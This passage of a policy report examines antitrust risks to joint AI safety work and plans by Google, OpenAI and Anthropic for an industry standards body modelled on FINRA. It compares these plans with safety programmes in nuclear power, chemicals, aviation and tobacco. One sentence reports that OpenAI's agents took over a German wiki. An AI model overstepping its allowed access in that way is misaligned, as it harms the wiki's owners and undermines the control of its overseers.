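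The companies can also point out that US law lets competitors lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt their rivals. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, but to private agreements made without either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that "private self-serving agreements" are no way to control such a dangerous technology.

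The four companies did not immediately comment, and three months is too short for a case like this to have resolved much. Even if the plaintiffs lose, every developer's lawyers now have a recent example of companies being sued after their executives discussed the pace of development in public.

### The case for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that developers face threats they can't handle separately, and that legal uncertainty delays them. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said, in a statement that Schiff's office published, that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". An exemption would be worth having even if the legal danger were small, because it would show whether companies had been withholding warnings for legal or commercial reasons.

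Only Congress can protect companies from private lawsuits, and *Buist* shows how quickly one can come. Gan's race model, discussed earlier, also somewhat supports coordinated delay.

It is less clear that ordinary threat sharing needs an exemption. FMF members have exchanged warnings since March 2025 without an AI-specific one, and the *Buist* lawsuit is about the pace of AI development, not threat sharing. The bill would make the most difference to coordinated delay, which is also where it could most harm competition.

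### The case for guidance alone

Most experts who answered the Chamber opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Officials can correct guidance within months if AI changes, whereas a badly drafted exemption may last for decades. Guidance can also give examples, such as how much a warning may reveal about an unreleased model. One expert noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, a good reason to review each plan separately.

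A review letter can take too long to help with an urgent flaw, but agencies can work faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about joint health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make the same promise for AI safety. Companies could still face private lawsuits, but a favourable letter would let them show a court that they had asked the agencies first.

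This approach works well for testing and for sharing information about threats, but poorly for a slowdown, because the agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court and do not currently want one.

### The case against any exemption

Opponents point out that the companies asking for an antitrust exemption already lead the market. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, reposted a Politico report in which two Republican senators rejected the idea. Josh Hawley refused to let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude. Ted Cruz's answer to executives who think they are about to destroy the world was "how about, don't."

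If the danger comes from the race between companies, Cruz's answer is too simple, because one company stopping by itself doesn't stop the others. A better version of the argument is that if AI is dangerous enough to justify a slowdown, the government should order one. A law would bind every developer, including those that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, and elected officials would be accountable for it. One of the Chamber's experts took this view, preferring rules that apply before a model's release over an exemption for companies whose incentives the expert didn't trust. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

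Congress may take years to pass a law, and a dangerous model could arrive sooner. A temporary antitrust exemption could help in the meantime if it required government approval, ended on a fixed date and made companies publish at least a summary of what they had agreed. The Schiff and Banks bill contains none of these conditions. Adding them would ease much of the fear of a private cartel, although an administration opposed to slowing AI would probably refuse approval.

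### The position in the EU

EU law has a similar prohibition in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but it gives companies a more explicit way to justify an agreement. They must show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. The Commission's 2023 guidelines allow companies to count some benefits to society at large if consumers in the affected market also benefit. That could help AI developers, because safer models would protect the public, including many of their customers.

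The companies have to assess all this themselves and prove it if the Commission or a customer challenges them. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. A separate exemption covers joint research, but not agreements that stop the partners from doing unrelated research independently. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A US exemption would not protect developers in Europe, so a joint delay that was lawful in California could still be illegal if it kept a model from customers in France.

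## Plans for an industry standards body

Developers can ignore the FMF's guidance without penalty. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members. Such bodies often operate under government supervision, but the three companies reportedly intend to start theirs without it.

### What rules add to advice

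The FMF advises developers to use outside assessors "where appropriate". A standards body could require developers to submit every model above a certain level of ability to an approved assessor 30 days before release. Outsiders could then tell whether a company had complied.

Common tests would also make companies' results comparable, and certifying assessors would stop developers from hiring ones who lack the skill or independence to find problems. Reporting rules would settle which incidents a company must disclose, to whom and how quickly. After its agents took over the German wiki, OpenAI complained that the industry had no such standard. Sanctions would give companies a reason to follow the rules even when compliance is expensive.

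To do this work, the body would need access to unreleased models, people able to test them, and test questions that the developers haven't seen. It would also need penalties that cost developers more than they save by breaking the rules. In a hypothetical case, proper testing would delay a launch by a month and cost the developer $300 million in sales. If the body catches half of the companies that skip the tests, a $20 million fine has an expected cost of only $10 million. The fine would have to exceed $600 million for skipping the tests to cost more, on average, than running them. A sales ban of more than two months would have the same effect, if the body had the power to impose one.

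### From policy papers to a working group

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, April 2026) proposed that Congress create a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for frontier AI. Thomas, then a Harvard law student, called the Frontier Model Forum a "proto-SRO" that lacked legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation in June. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Coin Insider reported that his plan would require outside audits for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

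OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gave the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests models. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to go ahead. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) was closest to Thomas's plan. It proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. At first, auditors would check each year whether a developer was following its own safety framework. They would report confidentially to the new body, after giving the developer a chance to correct what they had found. Audits against common standards would come later.

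On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more detailed proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested that developers voluntarily submit models to a standards body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would first write its tests with the developers, then build up its own secret ones, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

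Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that he envisioned a board with a majority of independent members. The timing helped him, because events in June had given developers reason to prefer a predictable test to sudden government intervention. The government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure.

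Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan and that the White House was reviewing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would have supervised the new body.

The White House never issued the order. A draft failed to win enough support within the administration, which had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer, according to earlier press reports cited in 新浪网's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting regularly since July, and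 they carried on without the government.

### What the companies have confirmed

The joint work that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September included plans for a standards body. The company traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the body comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which was published nine days later and relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan.

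| Point | Source |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI, on the record |
| The idea came from Hassabis's proposal | OpenAI, on the record |
| Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unnamed people |
| It should launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Unnamed people |
| It would start without government oversight | Unnamed people |
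| It would set rules for testing, incident reports and auditors | Unnamed people |

The companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive by early December, so the unconfirmed details in the late-September account may be out of date.

The lack of oversight is the most surprising detail, because all three companies had asked for a government role in June. OpenAI had written that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must set the rules. The companies may not have changed their position as much as it seems. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of The Information's report, the White House had told them to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. If so, the Standards Authority could be a first step towards a supervised body. But the companies could also get used to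 the unsupervised version and lose interest in government supervision.

### What the Standards Authority would do

The body would reportedly support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The last task would fill a gap, because commitments such as the White House commitments of 2023 are vague.

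The working group discussed candidates to lead the body, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list, so the list is better evidence of the kind of credibility the group wants than of who will run the body.

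By September, the working group had not decided whether the body should run its own tests. Certifying auditors instead would be cheaper and quicker to start. Running tests would give the body first-hand evidence, and independent test designers could keep their questions secret from developers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the annual pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million. At that rate, a hundred engineers would cost about $100 million a year, or about 33 times the FMF's 2025 operating revenue, before any spending on computing power.

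CAISI already tests some models, but according to 李, some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up and want to supplement its tests. The government could sensibly run the tests that need secret information about weapons, while the industry body covers subjects such as deception, which developers know more about. This arrangement would depend on a stable partner in government, but CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. The White House's June order on AI also put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026), so CAISI's role is uncertain.

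In his April article, Thomas suggested turning the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) into the self-regulator. The three companies seem to prefer a new organisation, likely in part because Meta, whose chief executive opposed the idea, has a seat on the FMF's board. The new body could still draw on the FMF's work, since Google's paper proposed basing some rules on FMF guidance. The FMF's director, Chris Meserole, has also backed a formal US standard for managing frontier AI risks, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A formal standard would give the new body a text to enforce, but such standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

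李 reports that the working group did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the rules might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The body would choose the benchmarks used to judge capability. It is unclear how the body could apply its rules to a company that had never agreed to them.

The published accounts describe no penalties for a member that fails to meet the body's standards. A voluntary body could publish the failure, fine the member under a contract, or expel it. But an expelled developer could still sell its models, and might gain by launching sooner than the members that stayed.

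The government could give developers a reason to join without a new law. Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy AI only from developers that meet standards approved by CAISI. Large private customers could require the same. This would put pressure on a company with many government and corporate contracts, but much less on one that gives its models away.

### How FINRA enforces its rules

The model for the plans is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. It oversees more than 3,000 firms, and the industry funds its $1.3 billion budget.

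FINRA's power rests mainly on compulsory membership. A brokerage firm has to join to trade securities for the public. FINRA inspects its members, investigates complaints, and can order a firm to pay a fine or compensate customers. It can also suspend a broker or ban one for life. The threat of expulsion is serious because a banned broker can't carry on outside FINRA.

The SEC supervises FINRA. FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC can reject, add to or delete them. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes first need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. A member can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

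| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Supervisor | SEC | A federal agency | None at the start |
| Strongest penalty | Permanent ban from the industry | No access to the US market, once tests are compulsory | None published |
| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Majority independent | Not announced |

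The Standards Authority would therefore resemble FINRA in having industry funding and technical staff, but it would begin without the legal powers FINRA uses to make brokers comply. In this respect it would be closer to the FMF, though its more specific rules and certified auditors would make it easier to see which developers were falling short.

### What FINRA's own record suggests

Even with those powers, critics have often accused FINRA of leniency. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said that its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. The $20 million example above illustrates this problem. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors.

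FINRA has also been slow to use its power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". In the first year, it applied the label to none, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it is not a neutral observer, but it based its count on public records of complaints and disciplinary cases.

Two older scandals led to reforms of financial self-regulators. In 1994, researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on self-regulators' governing boards. After Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in 2008, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. The Nasdaq reform happened because a government agency required it, and the Standards Authority would initially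 have no such agency above it.

None of this proves a government agency would have done better. Thomas points out that the SEC has reviewed the arrangement several times and each time concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweighed the risk of leniency. The SEC has some interest in that conclusion, because it would otherwise have to inspect thousands of brokers itself. FINRA's record is better evidence about which features to copy, particularly outside directors and a supervisor willing to step in, than about whether to have a self-regulator.

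### Speed and expertise

Supporters argue that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation, and that an industry body can pay market salaries, update a test within weeks and draw on people who know how developers train their models. Thomas proposes that companies lend staff to the committees that draft technical rules, while the body's permanent employees carry out inspections.

Congress could give a government agency most of the same advantages. OpenAI, for example, asked in its June paper for special hiring rules and competitive pay at CAISI. Thomas agrees in principle but replies that Congress doesn't write laws letting civil servants earn $1 million a year, whereas it has repeatedly created self-regulators for finance, electricity and other industries. That is a fair description of American politics, and it makes a supervised body attractive as a second-best solution.

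Speed is less of an advantage if the body has no reason to act quickly. Thomas warns that a self-regulator's easiest course is to write one acceptable set of rules and stop. He proposes letting the supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry's version is inadequate. Without a supervisor, the body would have to rely on public pressure or fear of future legislation.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

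Axios notes that a large developer already has the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to get through a certification process. A start-up would have to hire them. The three companies could therefore write rules in good faith that still raise their rivals' costs much more than their own.

Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those of most start-ups and universities. Thomas adds that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance costs little by comparison. This argument is good for a company that trains such a model from scratch, but weaker for one that gets close to the frontier cheaply by improving someone else's open model.

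Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are the harder problem. OpenAI can easily follow a rule that requires developers to monitor their users or withdraw a model when someone finds a flaw, but a company that has already released the weights cannot. Hassabis wants the same tests for open and closed models, with representatives of open-source developers on the board. Board seats would help, but those developers could still lose every vote. Nobody can recall a dangerous open model, which is also a real safety reason for treating open models strictly.

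Proposals differ on how to define the frontier and who should do it. Google's paper suggested starting with the 10^26 threshold for training computation and then switching to tests of dangerous abilities. Thomas would have the government supervisor decide when to change the threshold, because existing members have an interest in where it is set. Under the reported plan, the Standards Authority would define the frontier itself.

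### Capture

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst quoted by Kahn, called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap". Capture can also affect which problems a regulator addresses. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. A body that concentrates on biological weapons and cyberattacks may do that work well and still divert attention from harms that would cost its members more to fix.

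Thomas replies that any regulator can be captured, and that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, which a formal process with public comment would partly replace. Thomas also argues that rivals have reasons to want each other inspected, since each can follow some rules more cheaply than its competitors, and that the public can watch a dozen developers more closely than 3,000 brokers.

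Having so few members could also leave the Standards Authority financially dependent on each one. FINRA loses little of its income when it expels a firm, but if the three founders split the Standards Authority's cost equally, expelling one would remove a third of its income. To avoid this dependence, Thomas would fund the body through a charge on companies that sell computing power, and would let only the board remove its own members. He would also require new independent directors to win majorities among both the industry members and the existing independent ones.

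These are good protections, and the companies could adopt some without waiting for Congress. They could give outsiders a majority on the board, pay several years' funding in advance and let the body publish its findings without the companies' consent. The long delay over the FMF's advisory board gives outsiders good reason to want these protections in the charter before the body starts work.

According to 李, a person who had worked with the FMF raised a different doubt in The Information's report, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern, whether or not it solves the problem. The best test of the Standards Authority would be whether it ever delays a launch that one of its founders wanted.

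### Private bodies and public power

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand government power to private organisations. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a self-regulator's rules can't legally bind companies unless a government agency approves them. Some courts have also required that the agency be able to change the rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law that empowered horse racing's self-regulator on this ground, and Congress amended the law within weeks.

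Lawmakers can largely answer this objection by copying the SEC's powers over FINRA. Thomas would let the supervisor approve and edit rules, hear appeals and bring its own cases against developers. He would limit its edits to listed subjects and require it to give reasons, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will and might use a supervisor for political ends.

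The Standards Authority would avoid the constitutional problem at first, because a voluntary organization exercises no public power. For the same reason, it could not stop a non-member from releasing a model, and its members would face the antitrust risks described earlier if they jointly decided to delay their own models. If Congress later made the Authority's tests compulsory, it would have to put the Authority under a supervisor at the same time.

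Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety non-profit, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules. But in comments published by Kahn, he said he would want "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, along with independent audits of whether companies complied. Hassabis's version has the beginnings of such a roadmap, but he wants the tests to prove "effective and robust" first, and he sets no deadline for this and names nobody to judge it. The founders of the Standards Authority could write a deadline and a judge into its charter, for instance by asking CAISI to review the tests after a year and publish its verdict.

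## What joint safety programmes achieved in other industries

The Standards Authority has no record to judge yet, and the FMF has published few figures on its own record. But companies in older industries have run joint safety programmes for decades, and researchers have measured what some of those programmes achieved. Nuclear operators and airlines became much safer while they shared lessons from accidents and near misses. Chemical companies had mixed results. Tobacco companies used joint research to delay action against a product that was killing their customers.

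### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, the US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and by the end of 1980 every utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives INPO much of the credit for making the industry safer. The title fits the utilities' position, because an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all the others.

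INPO relies mainly on inspection by peers. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US government commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, and the commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO worked at the time. Every two years, a team of about 20 people assessed each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. Each assessment took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. These visitors could take good ideas back to their own utilities. INPO also posted useful lessons on a private website, without naming the plants they came from.

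INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades and charged lower premiums for the best plants. A utility that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance, and none ever left.

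INPO kept its grades from the public but told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems at individual plants. In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting such problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some staff were sleeping on the job. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. In other cases, INPO persuaded companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed a safety problem, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

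The best measurements come from *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), which followed 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 and estimated the risk that a running reactor would have an unplanned outage. Most of these outages begin with a scram, a rapid shutdown that puts great stress on the equipment and can set off further failures. Compared with 1976 to 1979, the average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980 to 1985 and 49 per cent lower in 1986 to 1991. The plants with the highest risk at the start improved most.

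The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* (2009) shows that unplanned rapid shutdowns (scrams) at US reactors fell from more than 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC was acting at the same time. The NRC placed at least two of its own inspectors at every site and kept several plants shut for years in the late 1980s. From 1988 it also required plants to carry out systematic risk assessments, according to UCLA Anderson Review. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent tightening of regulation. David and colleagues credit efforts led by the NRC. They also describe a large increase in operator training, which both bodies encouraged. The number of full-scale control room simulators in the industry rose from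 12 in 1979 to 71 by 1988.

The watchdog group POGO complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that at least 62 plants still lacked high-priority safety improvements, some of which the NRC had treated as settled since 1978. The oil spill commission notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too leniently, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

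Peach Bottom is good evidence that INPO could change a company's management. But the outage figures for its two reactors show no clear improvement by the 1986 to 1991 period, which includes the bad years before the shutdown. INPO probably made the industry safer, and the threat of the NRC probably made INPO more effective, but no study can cleanly separate their effects. Every utility joined INPO within about a year, so researchers have no non-members for comparison.

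### Chemicals

The chemical industry offers a better test because many companies stayed out of its programme. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. Members shared advice at workshops and adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

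King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could choose by how much, and saving office paper might have counted. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes.

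King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that US law required from the plants, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in a typical year was fairly small, about a tenth of the usual variation in companies' annual progress. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the ten years.

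One explanation is that membership protected poor performers from criticism, so they had less reason to improve. Another is that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it and pushed them to clean up. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that Responsible Care did harm, because the gap was no longer statistically clear once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

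Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. For companies with several plants, they used conditions at the other plants, which could make a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might lead a company to join, but would not directly change its emissions in Louisiana.

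By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of progress. A company might have copied its New Jersey clean-up in Louisiana, but this would probably make Responsible Care look better than it was, so it does not explain the increase. The size of the effect is less certain. In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a 7 to 9 per cent increase in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some calculations.

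The same two economists found that the programme worked much better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66.

The most likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people. So a company will readily use a rival's advice on preventing explosions, but it has less reason to spend money on reducing emissions, even if it knows how.

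### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care began peer reviews in 1996. Two years later, a campaign group asked members' plants for information that the programme required them to share. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only a quarter were willing and able to provide it. In 2002, the association decided to require outside certification. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that the industry was already citing outside verification that autumn in its reply to King and Lenox's findings. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and companies had to renew it every three years.

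Third-party certification made little measurable difference to emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

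The certificate covered a company's management system, so a company could pass without meeting any particular limit on emissions. There may also have been little left to gain on accidents, since Li and colleagues suggest that the programme's early safety benefit had already faded by the late 1990s, perhaps because non-members had caught up.

### Aviation

In 1997, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate of US airlines by 80 per cent within ten years. Airlines, aircraft makers, unions and the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), soon formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to work towards it. Its analysts studied past crashes, listed measures that might have prevented each one, and scored them by how much risk they would remove and how practical they were. Members then agreed to adopt the best ones voluntarily.

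The FAA says that the fatality risk of US commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. This risk is calculated by adding up the share of people on board who died in each fatal crash, then dividing the total by the number of flights. If 10 million flights included one crash that killed everyone aboard and another that killed a quarter, the total would be 1.25, or 0.125 per million flights. The result is roughly a passenger's chance of dying on a flight chosen at random, and a crash does not count as worse just because the aircraft was full.

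The 83 per cent measures how much safer flying became, not what the team achieved. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. For example, one of CAST's first priorities was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, but the FAA made it compulsory for airliners by 2005. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one more or fewer can noticeably change the percentage. Still, the improvement was faster than usual. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has calculated that the risk of dying on a flight worldwide has roughly halved every ten years since the late 1960s.

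Pooled flight data can explain little of the fall, because the main system for pooling it, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), began only in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit research company, runs ASIAS for the FAA and the industry. Airlines contribute data from aircraft recorders and reports from their staff. MITRE removes identifying details and looks for patterns, such as an airport where many crews approach too fast. An airline can compare its own record with the industry average but can't see a named competitor's record.

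Aviation's voluntary safety reporting programmes depend on legal protection for the people who report. The FAA generally may not use airlines' voluntary recorder data to punish them or their pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts, and US law shields much of the shared information from public release. A separate system, which NASA has run since 1976, lets pilots avoid a fine or suspension for most unintentional violations if they report them within ten days. In 2008, American Airlines and its pilots' union could not agree on protection from discipline, and their reporting programme lapsed.

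Data alone doesn't prevent accidents. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases they had been much closer, yet the FAA had left the helicopter route in place.

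### Tobacco

Cigarette makers also said they were cooperating for the public's sake. In January 1954, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, most of the large US companies published a joint statement in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and announced a joint research committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later.

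The committee and its successor gave scientists roughly $300 million over four decades. Many of the scientists were respected and did sound work, but much of it was basic research on disease that did little to establish whether cigarettes were dangerous. Lawyers helped choose some projects for their value in court. The companies could cite all this research as proof that the question was still open.

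Nobody outside the industry had the power to check what the companies knew, and the committee did not penalise them for hiding it. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had used the joint research body to defraud the public for decades. She also found that they had an understanding not to do certain research on smoking and health in their own laboratories, much as US carmakers allegedly agreed to hold back on pollution controls.

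Cigarette consumption dipped in 1953 and 1954, then rose from about 3,500 cigarettes a year per adult to more than 4,300 in 1963, the year before the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer. Advertising and filter tips, as well as the committee, helped to keep people smoking. In a 1998 legal settlement, the states made the companies close the research council.

### Comparing the four

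| | Nuclear | Chemicals | Aviation | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Peer inspections every two years | Self-assessment, then outside certification from 2005 | FAA inspects airlines; analysts check pooled data | None from outside |
| Sanctions | Bad grades, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Expulsion, not used in the first decade | None in the programme itself | None for hiding results |
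| Regulator in the background | Could close a plant | Enforced pollution and workplace rules | Could ground an airline | Very little power over cigarettes |
| Visible failures | Shutdowns and accidents | Explosions obvious, emissions much less so | Crashes obvious, near misses hidden | Disease appeared decades later |
| Outcome | Outage risk down 49 per cent | More pollution than at similar plants, fewer accidents | Fatality risk down 83 per cent | Consumption rose for nine years |

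Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 chemicals study, argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need an outside threat and impartial checks. The four cases support the need for an outside threat better than the need for impartial checks. Nuclear operators and airlines faced a regulator that could stop them operating. Chemical companies later added outside checks, with no clear benefit.

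A programme doesn't seem to need its own sanctions either. CAST had none, though an airline that ignored good advice still risked a crash, lawsuits and action by the FAA. Visible failures seem to matter more. The best evidence comes from the chemical industry, where one programme did better on accidents than on emissions, with the same members and rules for both.

The oil spill commission describes two more failures in which the government relied on an industry's programme instead of backing it up. In 2004, the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess much of their own risk under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme during the crash of 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The environmental regulator stepped back from controlling toxic coal ash in favour of a voluntary industry plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons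 of the ash.

Four or even six cases are too few to establish a rule. Nuclear power had nearly every helpful feature and tobacco had almost none, so comparing them can't show which feature mattered. The programmes also aren't a random sample.

Most of these programmes were voluntary, and Lenox (2004) warns in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that poor performers may join to hide among better ones. If researchers don't allow for this, a programme will look worse than it is.

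Timing can make a safety programme look more effective than it is. Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that the codes emerged in industries that people distrusted or thought unsafe. Such programmes often start after a disaster, when regulators, insurers and customers are demanding change, so safety would probably have improved to some extent without them.

### How frontier AI compares

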